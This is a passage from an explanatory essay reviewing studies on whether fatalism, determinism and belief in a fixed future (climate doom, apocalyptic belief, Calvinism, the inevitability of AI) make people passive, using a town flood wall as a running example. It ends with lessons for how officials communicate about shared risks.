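These surveys can't show that fatalism makes people do less. Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum came closer to showing this in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (2017) by changing what people believed. They suspected that people who think their own energy use has no effect stop seeing it as a moral matter, because an act that harms nobody hardly seems wrong.

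In a survey of 145 Americans, those who thought individual effort was more effective were more inclined to see energy use as a moral issue (a correlation of 0.59) and to plan to save energy (0.42). The correlation with plans fell to 0.18 after the researchers controlled for politics, feelings about climate change and belief in it.

In one experiment, 436 people read a short article about climate change with one of two endings. The encouraging ending said that steps such as turning down the heating were easy and had a strong effect on a person's own emissions, while the discouraging ending said that they were difficult and had almost no effect on the world's emissions. People who read the discouraging ending saw energy use as less of a moral issue (d = 0.28) and had weaker intentions to save energy (d = 0.31), but they were just as likely to support policies such as a charge for plastic bags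 (d = 0.03).

Salomon and colleagues added about a third of these people after analysing the first results. This can produce false positives, because each new analysis is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. The team calculated that the risk stayed close to the usual 5%.

Both endings could be true at once, because they measure the same steps against different totals. Salomon and colleagues cite an official estimate that the steps would save an American household six tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at a time when the world emitted 34 billion tonnes. One household's share of the world total is then:

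6 / 34,000,000,000 = about 1 / 5,700,000,000

If every American household took the same steps, the world's emissions would fall by about 2%. The discouraging article was therefore right that one household's steps make little difference, just as the fatalist at the town meeting is right about how a single payment affects the household that makes it. The article also called the steps difficult, and that alone may have put some readers off.

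Another experiment followed people for longer. It began with 296 people, some of whom read an article that didn't mention individual action, and 221 of the 296 answered more questions about eight days later. The more encouraging the article, the more energy people said they had saved since reading it. The effect was small (0.15 on Somers' d, which runs from −1 to 1). If we picked two people from different groups, the one who had read the more encouraging article would report saving more about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside. The averages suggest that the effect came mostly from the discouraging article lowering people's efforts.

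Participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked it against their electricity meters, so they may have given answers that matched what they had read. Salomon and colleagues reply that such people would also have matched their answers about policies and future intentions, yet the groups did not differ on either a week later. The reply is fair, but the lack of a difference in intentions is slightly awkward for their own explanation, in which the article affects behaviour partly through intentions.

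These experiments are the best evidence here that discouragement causes inaction. Participants read that their own share was tiny, but this did not make them climate fatalists in the strict sense. They could accept it and still think governments can stop climate change, which may be why their support for policies held up.

### Seeing the world as changeable

Some people may doubt climate action because they doubt that the world can change much. Psychologists say that people have a "fixed mindset" about something, such as intelligence, if they think it can't change, and a "growth mindset" if they think it can. Duchi, Lombardi and colleagues applied this idea to the whole world in *How a growth mindset can change the climate* (2020). They surveyed American adults, gave them a persuasive text about climate change and asked them each to name four new things they would like to do for the environment.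 Ten days later, people who saw the world as more changeable reported having done more. These people had also been more confident at the start that people could limit climate change.

Nobody changed these people's view of the world, so something else, such as their politics, could explain the link. In an earlier study by Soliman and Wilson, which Duchi and colleagues set out to extend, people who saw the world as fixed were also less willing to act. The study suggests that this was partly because they doubted that society could avert the consequences of climate change and partly because they doubted climate change itself. Someone who thinks the climate can't change because nothing about the world really can is not a fatalist. He sees no need for a flood wall because he expects the river to stay where it is.

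A fixed mindset also differs from determinism. A determinist can believe that the world constantly changes and that people change it, as long as she believes that earlier causes determine how they do so.

### Habits, policies and protest

In Salomon and colleagues' experiments, discouragement affected what people did at home but not which policies they supported. Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* describes a similar result from a global study, in which gloomy messages led people to share more climate information but put less effort into a task that helped the environment, while their support for policy stayed the same.

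*Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a 2026 study of ten emotions, found that people who felt more fear supported climate policies more (a coefficient of 0.20), and those who felt more dread supported them less (−0.24). Each coefficient is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of that emotion, with the other emotions held constant. Helplessness did not predict support (0.11, p = 0.21). The 418 participants, all in Britain, rated nine climate policies and, either before or after that, could do a deliberately tedious number exercise. The researchers would have a tree planted for each page a participant finished, up to eight. Finally, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt each emotion at that moment. The emotions together did not predict how many pages people finished.

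This seemingly reassuring result is only weak evidence about climate fatalism, because people reported how helpless they felt in general, and some may have been thinking about their jobs or rent. The findings on fear and dread are also uncertain. With ten emotions to test, a cautious researcher would look for p-values below about 0.005, and those for fear and dread were 0.032 and 0.010. Fear and dread are also so alike that it is hard to interpret a change in one while the other stays the same. Together with gender, all ten emotions explained only about 5% of the differences in support.

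The claim that despair makes people do less about climate change holds up worst for protest. University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 American adults, in which people who expected climate change to bring down social, political and economic systems were more likely to support radical action, such as sabotage or threatening company bosses. People who were only distressed about the climate were not. Pessimism had hardly made the first group indifferent, though expecting a collapse is not quite the same as thinking that nobody can prevent one, and supporting sabotage is very different from committing it.

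*Pareto climate economics* (Botta, Jansson and Richter, 2026) suggests why pessimism might push people in opposite directions. In its simple theoretical model of how present efforts affect future damage, pessimism and mistrust tend to split a society between those who want to do as little as possible and those who want an all-out effort. Optimism and trust draw people towards moderate policies.

The flood wall roughly illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the council could also build a cheaper, lower wall. Optimists are happy with the low wall because they think it would stop nearly every flood. Pessimists think it would be a waste of money, but some demand a high wall because they believe it would hold, while others refuse to pay for any wall because they believe none would. A survey that compared pessimists with optimists might find the same average support in both groups and miss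 the sharp division among the pessimists.

### Despair as an excuse, and despair from caring

Leibniz thought that people appeal to fate when the remedy is unpleasant, and some climate researchers suspect the same. The psychologist Adam Aron told Nautilus that saying it is too late is often "very self-serving", because it means one needn't do anything. Salomon and colleagues likewise say that people can justify their energy use by believing that their actions don't matter. If they are right, some of the link that Mayer and Smith found exists because people first decide not to pay and then decide that paying would be useless.

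Salomon and colleagues' experiment shows that excuse-making can't be the whole explanation, because they chose at random whom to discourage. But it doesn't show how much of the fatalism in surveys is an excuse. One way to find out would be to remove the cost of acting. If residents call a river's flooding unstoppable mainly to avoid a tax for a flood wall, fewer of them should say so once the national government offers to pay for it.

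Concern about the climate also complicates the surveys, because it may lead people both to despair and to act. *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, a 2025 questionnaire study of how people cope with climate change, distinguishes people who are apathetic from people who withdraw and stop following the news because the subject overwhelms them. Those who withdrew more had much stronger negative feelings about climate change (a correlation of 0.76) and also tended to have greener attitudes.

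This could hide real harm. Suppose that concern correlates at 0.4 with despair, that each standard deviation of concern raises action by 0.5, and that each standard deviation of despair lowers it by 0.2. The correlation between despair and action would then be:

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0

In this example, a researcher who measured only despair and action would wrongly conclude that despair does no harm. Fatalism can also look more harmful than it is, because people who don't care about the climate may do nothing and also agree that it is beyond our control.

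Distrust is a third possibility. In *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition*, members of a citizens' panel tended to become more pessimistic about reaching net zero emissions as they learned more about what it would take. The researchers suggest that many panel members saw that only the state could do the job and did not trust it to. A resident who thinks her council is incompetent has reason both to expect the wall to fail and to withhold her money, without either attitude causing the other. Distrust of the people delivering the warnings may matter too. O’Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) found in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* that people who saw gloomy headlines as more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their emissions.

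Climate fatalism probably makes people do somewhat less in their own lives. The surveys and the experiment agree on that, and the experiment addresses the possibility that people adopt fatalism as an excuse for doing little, though it tested a milder belief. Mayer and Smith's results suggest that fatalism also makes people less willing to pay. There is less reason to think it weakens support for policies that cost them little, and the evidence on protest is too limited and mixed to show whether fatalism makes people more or less likely to take part.

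### The missing question about determinism

None of these researchers asked people both whether they believe in determinism and whether they think climate change is unstoppable, so it is not known whether determinists are more likely than other people to be climate fatalists. The closest substitutes for belief in determinism are belief in an unchangeable world and belief in a controlling God. *Religiosity Moderates the Link Between Environmental Beliefs and Pro-Environmental Support* examines whether belief in a controlling God helps explain why views on the environment predict less well whether religious people support protecting it.

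One recent experiment comes closer to testing this. *Wired to fail?*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, concerns the popular idea that evolution has left people unable to deal with distant, abstract threats. The researchers planned to randomly assign people to read different explanations of why the world has done so little about climate change, to see whether calling inaction psychologically inevitable discourages them from acting. Calling it inevitable is a claim about causes, and implies that people were never going to decide differently. A determinist could still reject that claim by pointing out that people have built flood walls for centuries, and that whatever caused them to do so was also part of human nature.

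## Whether belief in a fixed future makes people passive

Climate fatalists think one danger is unstoppable. Some people go further and believe that history as a whole is heading for a particular end, such as the Second Coming of Christ, a workers' revolution or a world transformed by AI. If belief in a fixed future makes people passive, the effect should be easiest to see in this second group.

### Expecting the end of the world

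The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied such beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people think the end is near, and Billet's team suspected that other details matter too. In six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, they developed a questionnaire of 25 statements that yields five scores:

| Score | Question behind it |
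|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the world end? |
| Human cause | Will human actions bring the end about? |
| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? |
| Personal control | How much influence do I have over it? |
| Good or bad | Will the end turn out to be a good thing? |

They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, after publishing their analysis plan. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, reports that 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia.

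The researchers asked each participant about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal (such as pandemics) or technological (such as AI). Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The three actions, which Felton quotes from the paper, were spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

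*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. Those who thought a divine force would cause it were less supportive of such action. *Apocalypse now?* (UCI School of Social Ecology) also reports that people who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic measures.

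People can therefore expect a catastrophe soon without giving up. Someone who fears a nuclear war within ten years may think a treaty could prevent it, and the short deadline gives her a reason to hurry. The people who held back were those who thought the end was in God's hands. This fits the view that passivity depends on whether people believe they have power over the danger.

The survey is only indirect evidence about passivity, because only one of the three actions it asked about, the spending, resembles paying for a flood wall. A resident who trusts in God's plan may oppose martial law and still fill sandbags every weekend.

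The actions may also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. People who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported extreme action against it more strongly. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Perhaps people who expect a better world after this one object less to overthrowing the government.

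StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. Those shares correspond to substantial correlations of about 0.4. Political conservatism explained under 6% of the differences in end-of-world beliefs. StudyFinds compares this figure with the other two, but it measures a different outcome, so the comparison doesn't show that politics matters less to how people see risks.

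Billet's team controlled for conservatism and neuroticism, but a survey taken at one time can't show that the beliefs caused the responses. The team also divided the 1,409 people among five kinds of risk, with only about 280 for each, so the results are better evidence about global risks in general than about climate change or AI in particular.

### The Second Coming and climate policy

Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* quotes their estimate that belief in the Second Coming lowers by "more than 12 percent" the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act. That fall would include believers who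 agreed, but not strongly, so it does not mean that 12% of believers wanted the government to do nothing.

Barker and Bearce attribute the difference to how long people expect society to last. This differs from fatalism about the climate because a believer can accept that cutting emissions would work and still think the world won't last long enough to benefit.

The flood wall shows how short the remaining time would have to be. The wall costs 10 and prevents an average of 55 in damage. Suppose that it lasts 50 years and that the benefit is the same each year, which makes it 1.1 a year. The wall then pays for itself after:

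10 / 1.1 = about 9 years

A resident who is certain that the world will end in five years has a good reason to vote against the wall, but if she expects the end in thirty years, she should vote for it. Many Christians who await the Second Coming also think that nobody can know the date, so they have no reason to assume that it will come within nine years. This argument for voting no is stronger for climate policy, because much of the benefit arrives later.

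Billet's results count against this explanation, because people who thought the end was near supported more action. The two studies may still be compatible, since belief in a divine cause may have lowered support in both. Anyone who believes in the Second Coming believes in a divine cause, and Barker and Bearce's question could not separate that belief from the belief that time is short.

Politics is another possible explanation. Dolan (2013), in *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*, quotes Barker and Bearce's finding that 76% of the Republicans in their 2006 sample believed in the Second Coming. Republicans have many other reasons to oppose climate policy, and a survey can't easily account for all of them. Some Christians found the argument insulting. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* calls it "absurd" to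 conclude that believers don't care about future generations, though Barker and Bearce compared groups and did not claim this about every believer.

*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a 2026 study of several countries, describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal, a view compatible with valuing the present world.

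Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in the Second Coming, but they have tried to change a milder belief, the fixed mindset about the world, which holds that the world never changes. Jankowski, Sik and Job (2025), in *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, ran five online studies with 1,663 people and asked about COVID-19 and an imaginary pandemic. Their results did not support the idea that this mindset affects how people respond to a pandemic. This is a reason to be careful with the surveys, although the fixed mindset is very different from believing that the world is about to end.

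### Calvinists and revolutionaries

The Calvinists are a well-known example of people who believed in a fixed future and worked hard. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that fatalism was the logical response to their belief in predestination. In practice, he argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the doctrine made believers desperate to know whether God had chosen them. Their pastors advised them to work tirelessly at their trades, and they came to treat disciplined work as a sign of salvation, though not a way to earn it.

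Marxist revolutionaries thought that history was on a set course. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov defended them in an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. A critic had asked why anyone would found a party to bring about a revolution that was bound to happen, when nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov replied that human effort is one of the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. He also pointed to the Puritans, who believed in predestination and were among the most energetic people in seventeenth-century England.

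Plekhanov's answer is the one Chrysippus gave to the idle argument. It works for revolutions but not for salvation as the Calvinists understood it, because their salvation was what Chrysippus would call a simple fact, like an eclipse, which no amount of work could affect. The Calvinists' effort is therefore harder to explain than the revolutionaries'.

Calvinists may have kept working partly for ordinary reasons. They believed in predestination, the doctrine that God had already decided who would go to heaven, but a Calvinist farmer still had to plough if he wanted to eat. He also thought that God had commanded him to work. People who believe that one very important outcome is out of their hands still have many other reasons to act. For example, someone who believes that God has fixed the date of the Last Judgment may still want to repair a leaking roof.

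These examples show that belief in a fixed future doesn't have to make people passive, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because believers who founded churches and parties left more records than those who stayed at home. Petrova notes that doomsday movements have led to revolution in some cases and passive waiting in others. Historians and economists still dispute whether Weber was right about the effects of Calvinism.

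### Working for a good sign

Weber's explanation depends on people working to produce a sign of something they can't cause. To see why this is tempting, suppose that a Calvinist thinks God has chosen 200 of the 1,000 people in his town. He also thinks that 90% of the chosen work hard, compared with 30% of the others:

| | Chosen | Not chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 180 | 240 | 43% |
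| Do not work hard | 20 | 560 | 3% |

If he works hard, he belongs to a group in which 43% will go to heaven, compared with 3% of those who don't work hard. Working seems to greatly improve his chances, although God made the choice before he was born and nothing he does can change it.

The Calvinist confuses what an act indicates with what it causes, but this confusion makes him work harder. Someone who concludes that flood walls are useless because towns with walls have more floods makes the same mistake.

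Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people behave like this. They had 38 students hold a forearm in very cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. Some students were told that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a strong heart and a long life, and the others were told that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a good sign, though keeping an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart. Most of them denied that they had tried to change it.

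In the second experiment, students read one of two theories about who would decide an election. Under one theory, the result depended on how many of their own party's supporters turned out, and under the other, it depended on voters who belonged to no party. A single vote had the same effect on the result under either theory, but students were more willing to vote when they read that their own side's turnout would decide it. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. A student could take her own decision to vote as a sign that people like her would vote too, as if her own vote would cause theirs.

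The illusion could help pay for a flood wall. For a resident who cares only about her own house, paying $1,000 makes sense only if it raises the chance of a wall by more than 0.18, which it almost never does. But suppose she thinks that her neighbours are much like her, and that the town will probably build the wall if people like her pay:

If she pays: 0.7

If she does not pay: 0.4

The difference is 0.3, so she pays. If thousands of households reason this way, the town gets its wall. The same reasoning could also make the project fail, because a resident who stays in bed on a wet Saturday may take that as a sign that nobody else is filling sandbags. Philosophers disagree about whether it is always irrational to choose an act for what it indicates, but this reasoning can influence residents even if they haven't settled that question.

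It is less clear how common this behaviour is. The cold-water experiment was small, and the voting experiment measured only what students said they would do. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes four later experiments that test a related idea without repeating the original ones. Participants tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could, after being told that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

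Vagueness may matter because it lets people overlook that they are choosing the sign. A Calvinist could never be sure how hard he would have worked if he hadn't worried about his soul. A household either pays its $1,000 or doesn't, which leaves less room for self-deception. The voting result is a partial exception, since a student knows she is deciding whether to vote. But she doesn't have to deceive herself about her own choice to feel that others will decide as she does.

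Researchers also disagree about how self-deception works. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, model it as people sending signals to themselves through their actions, much as one person might mislead another. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues against treating self-deception as similar to one person deceiving another. On either account, someone who believes the future is fixed can still be eager to learn what it holds, and may work hard to get encouraging news about it.

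### The claim that nobody can stop AI

Some prominent people make similar claims about technology. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was the first to say in print, in 1983, that a technological "singularity" was bound to come. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life beyond recognition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and derived it from a law of accelerating progress that he traced back to the Big Bang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious, and thought such a transformation likely if technological trends continued and superintelligence was possible.

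In 1993 Vinge also argued that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because they would have so much to gain. In this argument AI is more like Plekhanov's revolution than an eclipse, because people who want it bring it about.

Believing that AI is inevitable has hardly made AI developers passive. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief creates pressure to build it first. A company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway may see no benefit in holding back, and may think the world will be safer if it finishes first. It reasons like the household that refuses to pay because its $1,000 won't decide whether the wall is built.

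Belief in inevitability could discourage the people who might regulate those companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. A recurring theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of proposals to pause AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen."

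Leach argues that this way of thinking led senators to dismiss laws that would slow or seriously reshape the technology. She also notes that companies contradicted themselves by presenting AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation might halt its progress. If a law could halt AI, its arrival isn't inevitable. The companies could reply that American rules would only move the work abroad, but other countries might agree to rules of their own.

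The remarks also differ in what they rule out. Dally was talking about algorithms already published, and he was right that nobody can recall them. That doesn't mean nobody can restrict more powerful systems that don't exist yet. Blumenthal was predicting what companies and governments would do, like the resident who thinks the landowners along the river will always get their way.

Blumenthal's prediction did not make him give up on regulation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for companies that develop advanced AI. He evidently thought a pause was hopeless but other rules still had a chance. Leach's analysis is good evidence that powerful people talked about AI as inevitable. It cannot show how such talk affected them, because she had no comparison group of similar senators who had not heard it. She also decided alone which remarks belonged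 to which theme.

### Pupils who feel that the future is closed

Researchers in Germany think they have seen such talk affect young people. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) describe "AI resignation", a feeling that AI is overpowering and inevitable and that one has little say in the future. The idea came from workshops on AI and social media in 2024 and 2025 with pupils aged 15 to 18, who repeatedly said they felt hopeless about the future and had limited power to affect it.

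Much of what the pupils described came from their own daily lives. They relied on ChatGPT for schoolwork and worried that it was making them worse at thinking. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. They set limits on their screen time, then switched the limits off and blamed themselves for lacking self-control. Siebold and colleagues think the pupils should blame the apps, whose designers want to hold their attention.

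Repeated failure of this kind could teach pupils that they can't control their own use of technology, which is different from concluding that nobody can control AI. The researchers think the two are connected, and that the companies benefit because resigned people don't resist. This is plausible but difficult to test. Workshops can reveal how pupils describe their lives, including worries that a questionnaire might miss, but not how common resignation is, whether talk of inevitability causes it, or whether resigned pupils do less about AI than hopeful ones. Siebold and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which young people are more politically engaged than earlier generations, even though they see few ways to shape the future.

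### Fear of AI and willingness to act

Larger studies have tested whether pessimism about AI discourages political engagement. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) first reports a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought that AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after controlling for politics and social background.

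The survey is limited evidence about the present for two reasons. Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, dates it to April and May 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. Pessimism about jobs was also mild. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports an average of 3.16 on a five-point scale, though it describes this as "well above" the midpoint of 3.

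Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Half of each group read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and the other half about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the difference must come from what people read. But with only two scenarios, it is impossible to tell whether the gloomy one discouraged people or the cheerful one encouraged them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of believing that the future is fixed, because it is between a bad future and a good one, and people could think of either as avoidable.

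For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. A comparison group read nothing, and the rest read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

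In the comparison group, 64% said that politicians should intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions, which called for different policies. The statements changed these figures by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

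The pessimistic statement made people want more government action and had no clear effect on their willingness to sign. The other two statements made people less willing to sign. Reassurance may have made a petition seem less necessary, just as a resident who is certain that the town will build the wall has little reason to contribute. The politician's promises complicate this explanation, because all three statements suggested that somebody was ready to deal with the problem.

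The groups no longer differed in their policy views when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Signing a petition is also a small act, and only about 3% of the sample signed on the petition website, far fewer than had said they would. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

Still, the comparison group is enough to show that pessimism about AI and a wish to control it often go together. About two-thirds of the group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and nearly as many wanted politicians to step in. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, another study from 2026, found a more direct link. People who thought AI mainly replaces workers, lowers wages and benefits only companies favoured taxing and regulating it. This is a correlation between opinions, so these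 people might still do nothing. But they don't sound resigned, and a government that wanted to regulate AI could count on their support.

In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo said it might help to explain that AI's future "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. The advice is sensible, but his team's experiments did not test it. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement came a little closer to testing it by calling the future uncertain, and it made people less willing to sign a petition. But people can believe the future is uncertain without believing they can influence it. A better test would give everyone the same forecast of job losses and tell only half of them that new laws could change the outcome.

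## What this means for public policy on shared risks

A council that wants to build a flood wall has to decide what to tell residents about the river and how to raise the money if many of them become discouraged. It may also wonder whether it matters that the local school teaches Crick's argument against free will. Governments face similar decisions about climate change and pandemics.

### Whether to keep determinism from the public

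Smilansky's view that most people are better off believing in free will gives officials a reason to keep quiet about determinism. The strength of that reason depends on how much support the wall would lose if everyone heard the case against free will. Researchers do not appear to have measured that loss, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its size.

*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow and colleagues, 2022), the meta-analysis of 145 experiments, reports that anti-free-will messages raised belief in fate by 0.13 standard deviations. Suppose that each standard deviation of fatalism lowers support for policies on shared risks by 0.2 standard deviations, a figure chosen only for illustration. Support then falls by:

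0.13 × 0.2 = 0.026

If 60% of residents back the wall and the strength of residents' support follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.026 standard deviations would lower that to about 59%. Among 10,000 voters, the wall would lose about 100 votes, which would matter only in a close vote.

The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the effect lasts until the vote, which the registered report by Genschow and colleagues gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that fatalism causes the fall in support. If some residents first decide not to pay and then call the flood inevitable, the true figure is below 0.2.

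A third assumption is that the message reaches everyone. If only one voter in ten reads it, the wall loses about 10 votes. Ordinary readers may also pay less attention than people in experiments. In the meta-analysis, belief in free will fell by 0.46 when participants had to summarise or rewrite the message straight away, but by 0.22 when they only read or watched it.

The estimate could also be too low. Years of exposure may have a larger effect than reading one page, and the message could lose votes without raising belief in fate, for example by giving people an excuse. A pessimist might replace 0.2 with 0.5 and use 0.23, the top of the confidence interval for the rise in fatalism. Support would then fall to about 55.5%, which is still a majority.

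Residents who found out about the secrecy might also stop trusting the council's flood forecasts. With the original figures, secrecy does more harm than good if it leads more than one in sixty supporters to oppose the wall.

A more honest remedy is for teachers to explain that decisions still have effects if determinism is true. In the experiment that included this explanation, fewer participants answered that decisions would have no effect under determinism, though many still did.

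### Frightening messages and hopeful ones

What officials say about the danger itself probably matters more. The largest test is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tried 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Gloomy messages increased sharing but reduced effort.

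The "doom" message presented alarming facts about climate change in the style of real news reports. The efficacy message described joint action that had worked, such as the repair of the ozone layer and protests that changed climate policy. Another group wrote a letter for a child they were close to to read in 25 years. Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of the tedious number exercise that pays for trees.

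| Outcome | Most effective message | Change from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Presenting climate change as close to home | +2.3 points |
| Support for policies (0 to 100) | Letter to a child | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Doom | +12.1% |
| Pages completed (0 to 8) | None | No message increased effort |

The doom message reduced the number of pages people completed. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, an analysis of 51,224 people from the same project, found that the efficacy message raised belief in climate change and support for climate policies among both liberals and conservatives. But that message did not increase the number of pages people completed.

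A gain of 2.6 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, is small, but it is five times the loss in the illustrative calculation about determinism. A council that wants to protect support for its wall would therefore do better to improve its leaflets than to worry about residents reading arguments for determinism such as Crick's.

The result for effort is less certain. More than half of the comparison group completed all eight pages, so their scores had little room to rise. The messages that reduced effort also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu's team adjusted for time, five of the 11 messages appeared to increase effort, but neither the doom message nor the efficacy message did.

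Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, addressed the problem of time directly. They gave 3,055 people from six of the countries repeated choices between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more money for charity. Half the choices benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. The doom message raised people's willingness to work for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, by about 3%. The efficacy message had no significant effect.

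This weakens the case that doom reduces effort, but does not settle the question. The researchers excluded 1,924 people, about a third of those who reached the task, because they had missed more than a fifth of the choices. This was a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but it may also have removed people who had become discouraged.

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) compared 17 approaches among 7,624 Americans. People's intentions to act increased most when they were asked to imagine living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise frightened them and presented the outcome as depending on what people did.

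They also found that people who learned how much various actions would cut emissions rated those actions as more effective, but did not plan to do more of them. This is awkward for the view that belief in one's power is what matters. But the ratings were about what would happen if many people acted, so participants may have accepted the figures and still expected everyone else to do nothing. Residents may need evidence that their neighbours will act, as well as evidence that the wall will work.

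### When an accurate figure discourages people

Accurate information sometimes discourages people. In the pandemic experiment, a higher but accurate estimate of how fast the virus spread made some people slightly less willing to take precautions. Officials who are tempted to leave such figures out can usually solve the problem by adding a second figure that shows how much action would reduce the risk. For example, a 60% chance of a flood sounds hopeless on its own, but residents have a reason to vote for a wall if they also know that it would cut the chance to 5%.

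Suppose the engineer then finds a weakness in the design and raises the chance of a flood with the wall from 5% to 30%. The council might want to keep quoting 5%, to keep spirits up. It has no need to, because the wall is still worth building. With the earlier costs of 10 for the wall and 100 for a flood, the expected losses are:

With the wall: 10 + 0.30 × 100 = 40

Without the wall: 0.60 × 100 = 60

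If the engineer instead finds that the chance of flooding with the wall is 55%, the expected loss with it rises to 65, and the town should not build it. If the council exaggerated the wall's benefits in that case, the town would waste money and people would be kept from moving to higher ground. Exaggerating gains the council little even when the wall is worth building.

Officials should still correct exaggerated fears. If residents think the river would overtop any wall and the engineer knows that it wouldn't, she should say so. Officials should also correct mistakes about other people, such as the Canadians' belief that four in ten of their compatriots had given up on the climate, but they shouldn't expect much to change as a result. In the global test, telling people what share of their compatriots saw climate change as an emergency did not change their own beliefs, support for policies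 or willingness to share information.

### Which policies depend least on morale

In the global test, belief in climate change already averaged about 86 out of 100, and policy support about 72. Because both were high and the messages added little, Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that governments may need to prioritize top-down changes, such as regulation and investment.

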